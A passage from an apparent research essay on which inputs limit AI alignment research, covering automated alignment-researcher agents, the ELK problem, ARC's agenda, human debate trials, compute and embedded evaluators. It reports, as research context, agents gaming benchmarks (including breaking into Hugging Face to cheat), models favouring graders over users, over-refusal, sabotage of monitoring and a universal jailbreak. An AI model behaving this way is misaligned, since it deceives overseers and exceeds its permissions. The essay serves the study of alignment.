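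All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, probably largely because of the rules. A method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one benchmark or damaged the model's general abilities too much. Researchers would normally respond to such a result by fixing the problem and trying again, but these researchers could not, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better incentives and more time to develop strong ideas.

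People and agents also put in unequal amounts of labor. Thirty ideas at up to eight hours each come to at most 34 human hours per failure, which would cost about $5,100. Five AARs could spend 240 hours on a failure for less than a fifth of that, not counting the cost of processors. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether people or agents have better ideas, but stronger evidence that repeated attempts are worth their cost on these problems, because agents make each attempt cheap.

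In at least one case, the human and AAR ideas were very similar. The best human idea for deception and the best AAR method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave in a neutral conversation. The AAR added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. This taught the model to respond to whether the statement was true instead of just contradicting the user.

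### Human direction and new ideas

The AARs did about equally well whether they started from one of the human ideas or chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches of each kind to test whether people might still be useful for choosing where agents start. An AAR given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could then change it or abandon it for something better.

In a further experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams with no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams in which each of the five AARs had a different one. They ran each type of team seven times. The five different ideas made the early attempts more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all three types of team had largely settled on one family of methods. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though the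 difference was within the margin of error.

These results seem to contradict the weak-to-strong study, where different starting points helped a lot. The August agents used a newer model and began with a survey of the literature, and most of their problems already had a well-known remedy. Any of these differences could have made directions less useful. The null result is based on many more runs, but it is weak evidence about problems without a well-known remedy. It also doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas, since every search began with a survey of research done mostly by people.

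The AARs relied heavily on that research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that had already been published. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, though, the AARs switched to a different training method once it did better.

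In one sycophancy experiment, more data did not make up for the loss of these techniques. Chen and colleagues restricted the AARs to ordinary supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, but let them create as much data as they liked. The best method closed only 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26% when the AARs could use any training method. Allowing one additional technique, which keeps the model's answers close to those of a frozen copy, raised the figure to 18.7%. The experiment covered only one type of failure in one model.

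Chen and colleagues also ran two searches that required new ideas. An AAR could train a method only if another Claude model rated it above 60 out of 100 for how unlikely a researcher was to think of it. The winning method's rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human ideas scored 36 and 41.

Higher novelty had mixed effects. For sycophancy, the share of the gap closed rose from 23% to 34%, but the novel method did worse than the conventional one under Petri and was barely better than no training. For power seeking, the benchmark score stayed at 41% while the Petri result improved greatly. Agents can evidently depart from the literature when required to. Two searches are too few to show whether doing so usually helps, and one model's rating of another's originality is not strong evidence of a new insight.

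### Larger models and an unfinished Claude

In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues had AARs work on a somewhat different list of ten failures at once, using open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve AARs spent a week directly optimizing each model's Petri scores. They closed 21.6% of the gap on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger one. The larger model's best result came 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. Higher scores were possible, but mainly from models that had started refusing harmless requests, and the rules excluded those models.

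These searches needed far more compute. With eight processors for each agent, a week-long search had about 16,000 processor-hours available, while training 150 methods for half an hour each on one processor takes 75. Agents can make many attempts at a problem without using much compute only if each attempt uses very little.

The most realistic test used a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, try to align it, to imitate a future in which AI systems help to align their stronger successors. As the AAR, Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

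This does not mean that 60 hours of automated work can replace most of a company's alignment training, because the AAR was optimizing the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure, and the audit covered only ten failures. The checkpoint had also already received some training on alignment-related data, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The result is still notable for the labor question because the agent worked on a frontier model, and the weak-to-strong study's only production test had found no clear gain.

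### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much less convenient work. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper good enough for the conference. One of the original authors then reviewed the result. In this setup, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewer has spent months on the same question.

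One question, from a paper with authors at UK AISI, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving data that no longer resemble the data it is suited to. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, as did most of Chen and colleagues' AARs. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for processors.

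The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected technical errors that the agents could not resolve.

The research was poor. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had failed to build could not exist, an inference its reviewer called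 "highly non-scientific."

Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the study, as they needed to. Over some fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults.

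They repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's agent software. That agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes in the data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again failed to make a new contribution. The failures were therefore probably not specific to one model or set of tools.

Two papers are a small sample, though. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Several leading members of the team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth reporting. Kirgis and colleagues released their reviews and much of the supporting material so that others could check their judgment, and they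 plan further trials with newer models.

### What the extra labor could and could not do

Opus 4.8 did well in one setting and badly in the other, so the model's general ability cannot explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' AARs received a score after each half-hour training run and could see what had worked for the other agents, so an AAR that chose a poor idea could recover on the next attempt. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether a failed test meant the idea was wrong or the test was too weak, and a bad decision on the first day could spoil the remaining five days.

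The Anthropic studies therefore give good evidence that labor limits alignment work that improves methods for a known problem, when a score already exists, experiments are short and there is plenty of literature to build on. Much of safety post-training fits that description, as does the part of scalable oversight that researchers can turn into a weak-to-strong task. The studies are an imperfect version of the ten-percent test because every additional attempt used processor time as well as labor, though the extra compute was modest for small models.

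People had already specified these problems. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. The choice of benchmarks had a large effect. When a team of AARs optimized only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%), neither of which the team had optimized. Extra labor was useful only after someone had chosen a good set of benchmarks, and even good benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

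More hours from skilled people might well have sped up work on the two open-ended questions in Kirgis and colleagues. The original authors had made enough progress on them in months of ordinary research time to write conference submissions, so the agents' results do not show that the questions were insight-limited. Giving these agents more hours would not have helped, because they already had money and time left over that they could not put to good use. An agenda can be short of researchers and still gain little from cheap AI labor if the agents lack the skill it needs.

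Even then, agents could take over the execution, as in the 100-day empirical project described earlier. Some mistakes in the shadow evaluations, such as dropping a promising hypothesis after testing it on a few artificial examples, look like ones a supervisor could have caught in a short meeting. None of the three studies had a researcher check the agents' work each day and redirect it, so none measured how much faster a researcher would be with such agents.

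## Which agendas are waiting for new ideas?

Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on questions where people had already made progress. Some researchers make the stronger claim that, in parts of alignment, even skilled people could spend far more time on the known methods and still fail, because nobody has had the necessary idea. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he thinks they could all fail at around the same time. Training might keep producing models that only try harder to avoid penalties, while people could no longer recognize malicious behavior even when someone pointed it out. More effort on the same methods would not help then, and any delay people managed to arrange would probably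 last months or years, not decades.

That estimate leaves a 70–80% chance that existing methods could work. Even then, Christiano thinks AI might take over because developers applied the methods badly, and he counts this among the main arguments against projects like his own. In that case, extra labor on known methods would be very valuable. He therefore argues that only some alignment problems need new ideas, and that people should start on those early.

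### A camera that shows the diamond

The best-documented of these problems is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out for ARC in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system uses a model called the predictor, which predicts what a camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system then takes the actions whose predicted footage people would like best. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the footage. They would give the same rating to putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera as to stopping a thief.

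The predictor can only predict that footage correctly if its calculations include the fact that the camera would show a picture. ELK is the problem of training a model to report such facts. The obvious method is to add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope it stays accurate in complicated ones.

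Two different reporters would get perfect scores in that training. A "direct translator" finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and reads off the answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and answers with that. The two disagree only when the footage would fool a person, which is when people need the reporter. More training examples of the same kind would not help to tell them apart, because both reporters would get every one right. If the people labeling the examples occasionally made mistakes, training would favor the simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

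### Why more work on the same methods doesn't solve it

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a case in which it would produce the wrong reporter.

The builder might ask a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't check, so the observer sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would then make mistakes in training. But the breaker can describe a reporter that simulates a person who checks all hundred. That reporter would pass the new training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

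The builder could then give people AI assistants to teach them the missing physics. The breaker replies that turning everything the predictor has learned into human science might take far more computation than training the predictor, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little computation. They assumed for this step that debate and similar methods would work as well as anyone could hope, so even complete success with those methods would leave ELK unsolved in the worst case. People could instead adopt the predictor's own picture of the world, but that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. ARC calls the task of matching human concepts to the predictor's "ontology identification", and Christiano and colleagues could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

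Other proposals add a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = error in the answers + λ × cost of the reporter

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty on size. Both reporters make no errors in training, so the penalty selects the smaller one. The translator could be smaller, since it needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. If the dictionary takes 2 million parameters and the simulator 10 million, for example, the penalty selects the translator. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor does, while the simulator stays the same size. If the dictionary reached 50 million parameters, the same penalty would select the simulator.

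Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalizing computation time, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They left open whether well-chosen training data could make that advantage large enough. They also considered penalizing reporters that would work with many different predictors, but found a counterexample to that too.

ELK is limited by insight in the sense that it still lacks a feature that separates the translator from the simulator in every case. A team could try all these penalties on real models at every possible setting, and some might work quite well, but this tuning is unlikely to reveal such a feature.

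The conclusion depends on a demanding standard, under which one imaginable failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to replace it. People who would settle for a reporter that is usually honest on current models have plenty to do without a new idea. The research group EleutherAI took up the problem as an empirical project in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) developed ELK as an approach to scalable oversight. Christiano and colleagues also saw many unexplored approaches, and hoped that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress or at least understand clearly why the problem was hard.

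### What became of the problem

Progress took longer than that. A visitor to ARC recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments on current models. ARC ran some experiments on a related problem, estimating how likely a model is to produce a very rare output. According to *Low probability estimation*, an account of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, the team used language models with one to four layers. The best methods that ignored a model's internals beat the methods that used them. The team then moved to theory on simpler networks.

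There it found a more precise question, which is whether people can estimate anything about a network at least as well by analyzing its weights as by running it on random inputs. The conjecture that they can is called the matching sampling principle. If true, it would be useful for safety because random tests usually miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. An estimate based on the weights might detect the danger even if no test triggers the failure.

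Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress that year as the fastest its author had seen since 2022, and attributes most of it to the more specific goal. This is one insider's impression, which ARC has no measure of progress to support. But it is what one would expect if the agenda is limited by new ideas, since a better question would then help more than extra hours on the old one.

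In Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the researcher Mike Winer gives his own account of the plan as it stood in 2026. He does not say which input limits each part, but his descriptions suggest an answer:

| Part of ARC's plan | State in 2026 | Probable shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a network's behavior from its weights | Beats sampling for some networks with random weights; different people can extend it to other types in parallel | Researcher hours |
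| Finding the structure that training adds to a network | ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example | New ideas |
| Handling real-world data | Went within months from a mystery to a series of bounded questions | Hours from people who know the agenda well |
| Choosing what to align a model to | Hardly anyone at ARC has worked on it recently | People who know both ARC's methods and the wider field |
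| Detecting good results that a model reached for the wrong reasons | Nobody has stated it as a precise conjecture | New ideas |

The last row is the closest to ELK. In the vault example, a detector would have to detect when the footage looks fine because of a fake picture rather than because the diamond is safe. Winer writes that he can't begin to explain how such a detector would work, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can. ARC has mostly set this part aside.

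Even the word "mechanistic", which ARC uses for the kind of estimate it wants, has no clear definition, though researchers can evidently do useful work without one. Winer illustrates the idea by estimating how many numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect 50% and treats the numbers as independent, so the 1,000 results count only for those 1,000 numbers, and the estimate rises to just 50.000002%. This method doesn't rely on unseen cases resembling the ones already seen. ARC wants to treat networks the same way because a deceptive model might behave well on every input anyone has tried.

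ARC is still far from its goal. Christiano says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks. Its plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives the second assumption less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's work obsolete. If the approach is wrong, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

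The agenda is also small. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts it at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, so a few more good theorists could make a noticeable difference. ARC is also hiring someone to lead the automation of its research, because language models can do more and more of its technical work. So although there is a strong case that the agenda is limited by new ideas, some of its work is ready to be given to language models.

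### Africa's four categories

ARC's plan mixes several kinds of work, and Africa offers a way to separate them. He names five properties that determine how soon AI can take over a research task: how easily people can verify the output, how well they can specify the task, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines. Because these properties tend to go together, he sorts tasks into four categories.

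| Category | Examples from alignment | Africa's expectation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Building a debate protocol from a full description; proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | Near-full automation of most tasks within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Working out what a feature in a sparse autoencoder represents; designing a new evaluation for sycophancy | Continued progress, probably slower in theory than in experiments |
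| Formalization | Deciding whether a model's "persona" is a cluster in its internal activity or a state that its behavior tends to return to | About twice the speed, with no step change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding which threats the field should concentrate on | Probably the last work that AI takes over |

Africa thinks most of his team's agendas are stuck at formalization, including the three out of five that lack precise questions. That proportion may not hold for the whole field. Africa cites internal experience at UK AISI, whose alignment team has made formalization part of its job. UK AISI plans to sketch safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and use them to find gaps in promising agendas. It hopes to turn many of these gaps into well-defined problems for existing fields, so its team will naturally work on agendas that still need precise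 questions.

The factor of two is Africa's guess about working with AI as a sparring partner. A model might propose 20 ways to formalize a concern, and a person would decide which one captures what matters. If AI sped up only the proposing, the work couldn't go twice as fast unless proposing had taken at least half the time. Researchers who spend most of their time judging would gain less than that.

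Africa calls this improvement modest, but it would make a large difference to a theory group. In the 100-day theoretical project described earlier, doubling the speed of conceptual work saved far more time than faster execution did. An agenda that lacks ideas can still speed up considerably if AI makes people somewhat better at finding them.

### The forecast after seven months

Africa's 18-month period ends in September 2027, and less than half of it has passed. His prediction about specified execution looks good so far. In Kirgis and colleagues' projects, agents did nearly all the engineering, and Christiano says ARC uses AI extensively in its technical work.

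Africa's forecast for mathematics seems to have been too cautious. He tentatively expected well-specified theoretical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind experimental machine learning. At the time, the best model scored 37.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated. The corrections make an exact comparison difficult, but such a high score is hard to reconcile with a long lag. However, these problems are already precisely stated, so the result has little bearing on formalization.

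His projections of the length of tasks AI can complete are harder to check. In his moderate case, models would complete tasks of about two days by October 2026. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026), so it cannot use its current tasks to check this projection.

There is little evidence on formalization. Africa knew of no good benchmark for it, and Chen and colleagues' experiments started after people had chosen what to measure. Kirgis and colleagues' agents made poor choices, which fits Africa's forecast, but the agents started from questions that people had already found. Christiano warns that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" even when AI is speeding up everything else. He and Africa know the work well, but they also have reason to value human judgment highly. Nobody has measured the factor of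 two. In a fair test, researchers would formalize a vague concern with or without AI, and experts would compare the results without knowing which were made with AI.

Africa allowed that his forecast could fail suddenly if better methods of checking claims about alignment turned formalization into ordinary technical work. ARC's experience with real-world data suggests that such a shift can happen within months, at least in one part of an agenda, though Winer does not say whether AI contributed to ARC's.

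### Experiments depend on concepts too

Experimental agendas may need new concepts too, although the four categories might suggest otherwise. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research argued this with an example from neuroscience. The commenter wanted to know how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found two answers, about one millisecond and about ten.

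The commenter explained the conflict between the one-millisecond and ten-millisecond measurements by saying that one of them relied on a mistaken assumption. A chemical can apparently clear from the gap between two cells well before any cell has reabsorbed it, so timing one process does not give the time for the other. A scientist who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements and get the same two answers. Most other methods would agree with ten milliseconds, but because the one-millisecond result would keep recurring, the scientist would eventually conclude that biology is messy and that the answer depends on the method.

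To discover this, somebody had to suspect that one of the experiments was not measuring what its authors thought. Repeating the experiments would never have revealed it. The commenter expected that some experimental alignment research has the same problem. That is a reasonable worry about any benchmark for a trait such as deception, because a model could improve its score without becoming more honest.

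Carlsmith agrees that ordinary science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but he defines conceptual research as work that people can't evaluate much with experiments or formal methods. By that definition, even Einstein's theory of relativity does not count, because scientists could check its predictions and its mathematics. If an AI proposed that reabsorption takes longer than clearing the gap, scientists could probably test that too. Carlsmith also expects companies to make AI good at this kind of thinking, because they will need it in every science.

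The commenter was still not satisfied, because a researcher can usually verify a flaw that an AI points out but can't verify that there are no flaws when the AI reports none. Carlsmith replied that this resembles the problem of getting good suggestions from AI in any other field, as long as the AI is not deliberately withholding ideas.

His answer is persuasive about checking ideas, but it does not settle whether anyone will have them. The puzzle about neurotransmitters was stuck until somebody questioned the assumption, and after that it needed only a test. An experimental agenda can therefore be held up by the lack of an idea too, though it has an advantage over a purely theoretical one because experiments can expose a bad idea fairly quickly.

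### Interpretability, oversight and agent foundations

Much interpretability research can proceed without new ideas. For example, a detector that catches most lies would be useful even without a complete theory of the network. But more work with a known tool is not always worthwhile. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists an update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and gave them lower priority. Ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain everything a network has learned, is much closer to being limited by a lack of new ideas. Christiano doubts that any existing approach can fully explain even the small networks that ARC uses as test cases.

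In scalable oversight, the weak-to-strong task already has a score, which agents quickly improved. Africa reports that Google DeepMind's work on debate went slowly despite a very strong team with access to automation. The juries' judgments were too closely correlated, and the team needed benchmarks and datasets to improve against. More hours from skilled researchers would probably help with both problems. The obfuscated arguments problem and worst-case ELK, however, need a method that nobody has yet described.

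*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains how UK AISI tries to make oversight research less dependent on rare insights. Its alignment team breaks broad safety claims into smaller problems that people can work on in parallel and check by proof or experiment. When this succeeds, a part of the agenda that lacked ideas now mainly needs researcher hours. Someone still has to choose the right problems, which takes a kind of judgment that Africa does not expect AI to supply soon.

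Agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that studies concepts such as agency and optimization, is the clearest case of an agenda limited by a lack of new ideas. MATS, a program that trains alignment researchers, runs a theory track on the assumption that some of the hardest problems need new foundations in mathematics and philosophy, not just experiments on current models. If that is right, researchers could waste thousands of extra proofs on a definition of agency that leaves out something important. Cheap labor could still help them reject bad definitions sooner by working out what each one implies.

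## When do compute, human data, model access or institutions set the pace?

A team with a precise question and plenty of agents may still have to wait for processors, volunteers or a company's permission to study its models. Adding agents doesn't directly provide any of these, though it can sometimes reduce how much of them the team needs.

### Experiments that use a lot of compute

Alignment experiments get expensive when the behavior under study is rare and takes an agent a long time to show. If an agent sabotages its monitoring once in 1,000 tasks, a team needs to run about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each task is a question that takes the model half a minute, the test takes 25 hours of running time and costs $100 at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. If each task takes the agent eight hours, the test costs $96,000, and comparing ten safeguards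 would cost nearly $1 million.

Other experiments need a long training run because the behavior they study develops during the run. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehavior, has studied this with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. A half-hour training run on a small model may end before any such behavior appears.

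Ambitious interpretability could require even more compute. When Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, they estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than it took to train the model.

Researchers avoid most of these costs by trying ideas on small models first. This works if the small model has the same flaw as the large one and the fix doesn't depend on the model's size. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over to models a few times larger, but one of the weak-to-strong methods brought no clear gain in Anthropic's production test.

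Later training may also undo a fix, which Chen and colleagues did not test. A short run can rule out fixes that disappear almost immediately, but finding out whether the others last takes a long run. Researchers may also need new benchmark tasks for larger models, because tasks that challenge a small model can be too easy for a larger one.

More labor can make the shortage of compute worse. If 5% of methods pass a small test, a search over 150 methods produces seven or eight candidates to test on a large model. Ten times as many agents might produce 75, but the laboratory would have the same number of processors to test them on.

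### How much compute safety teams get

Compute does not limit most alignment theory, and probably does not limit searches that use half-hour training runs. Some alignment researchers doubt that it limits their field at all, but there is some evidence that it does inside large companies. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. When Leike left in May 2024, he said his team had sometimes struggled for compute. UK AISI's Alignment Project offers grantees cloud computing credits as well as money, which suggests that outside researchers are short of compute too.

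In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, though participants disagreed about whether more engineering could remove it. The interviews are only weak evidence about alignment because they were about AI research in general, and safety teams may run fewer large experiments than teams building new models.

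Leike's team was short of compute even though its company had a lot of it. Automated research could make such shortages worse, because processors become more valuable to the teams building the next model once agents can keep them in use. Companies might also sell less compute to outsiders. But several companies have large amounts, and outside researchers would need only one of them to keep selling access to a good model.

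### A debate trial with 507 people

Debate aims to help human judges, so researchers eventually have to test it on people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses. Each person saw two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft or lab-grown embryo models, and chose the one they thought was true. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again.

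Accuracy among the 92 judges in the main debate condition rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant that argued for an assigned answer. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Debate raised the accuracy of judges who had started with a false belief about the technology from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. AI judges with no planted beliefs averaged about 80% on the questions before seeing any debate, so a person could have done better by asking one of them. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust the model's own answer, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does show that the human judges still had much room to improve.

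*Confirmation bias* (2025) used a harder comparison. In its two human studies, people who received extra help with oversight did no better overall than people who simply consulted a model that was free to give its own answer. According to the paper, no known published test had shown an oversight method beating this approach with human judges and a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues' trial does not fill that gap, because their consultant had to defend the false statement half the time.

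They also collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges, almost 150 times as many as from people. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. Nobody could have predicted the human result from these figures. More AI judgments would have made the results for AI judges more precise, but would not have shown what people would do.

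### Why agents can speed up only part of a human trial

Judging debates doesn't take long. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) collected 448 debate sessions of about 11 minutes each, or some 82 hours in total. Finding suitable judges took several steps. The researchers shortlisted 158 people from 650 valid responses to a recruitment survey, and 68 qualified judges from that group completed sessions with an AI consultant. The researchers had to wait for these sessions to finish before picking 51 of the judges for the debates, based on their performance.

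Agents can write the survey, generate the debates and analyze the answers overnight, but they can't read the debates for the human judges. A person who has already judged a debate can't judge it again without being influenced by the first time, so each time researchers improve the procedure, they need new people or new questions.

Even so, agents could remove much of the delay between short trials. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that designs an experiment, posts it on a recruitment site and uses the responses to design the next one. Participants typically spent six to eight minutes on a task and earned $0.80. The studies ran under a Princeton ethics protocol for simple computer tasks with minimal risk.

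Trials that involve discussion or long-term effects are harder to speed up. In Carro and colleagues' group condition, a researcher had to coordinate each three-to-ten-minute discussion. A study of how six months with an AI assistant changes people's judgment takes at least six months, however many agents help. Participants in a workshop described in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) complained that such long-term studies are scarce and that companies hold much of the data on how people use AI. But the barrier they mentioned most often was a lack of theory about human-AI interaction, so more data alone may not be enough.

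Sometimes more participants would clearly help. To see whether the benefit of debate carried over, Carro and colleagues asked 89 people about a question related to the one debated. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. If that were the true rate, a trial would need roughly 275 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from guessing, and more after correcting for the study's other tests. These participants earned an average of £19.63 an hour, so most funders could afford the extra people.

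Money for participants is therefore probably not the main obstacle. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) points to technical researchers' lack of training in human studies, the difficulty of ethics review for newcomers, and grant programs that have favored technical work. Agents could help with the paperwork, but an ethics board still has to approve each study.

Another option is to replace some human participants with AI agents. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) describes a tool that turns published studies into protocols that agents can run. One research team is using it to test whether agents can validly stand in for people in international business studies. Another uses it to find faults in decision-making experiments before recruiting anyone. This second use is safer because the final data still come from people.

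Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having AI rate every item and people rate only a sample, with more human ratings where the AI's ratings predict them poorly. In a simple version with plenty of AI ratings, the number of human ratings needed for a given precision is multiplied by about 1 − r², where r is the correlation between human and AI ratings. A correlation of 0.7 reduces 1,000 human ratings to 510, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces them only to 910. The correlation in oversight research may often be closer to 0.3, since Carro and colleagues found that people and AI judges responded differently to debate.

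### What outside researchers can do with different kinds of access

A public interface lets researchers send prompts to a model and study its answers, which is enough for most benchmarks, much red teaming and debates like those above. Open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, also let researchers retrain the model and change its internal activity. Carro and colleagues needed open weights when they tried to plant beliefs in AI judges by holding the judges' internal activity within a chosen range. They could do this only with three small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had to rely on written instructions for the closed models.

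In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That delay is tolerable for research on a lasting problem such as sycophancy, but it would matter more if AI progress sped up. If progress became five times faster and the lag stayed at four months, open models would be behind by what is now 20 months of progress.

Open weights also don't help check a particular company's safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. More red-teamers, human or AI, would not have helped without access to that version.

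Some questions require internal checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training. Chen and colleagues needed one for their experiment on an unfinished Claude. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development than outside testers usually look. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, which testers could not learn from any copy of the model.

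### What the September pledges have changed

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access."

Anthropic chose Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promises Faculty access comparable to an employee's and will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, but Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

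OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the terms:

| Organization | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
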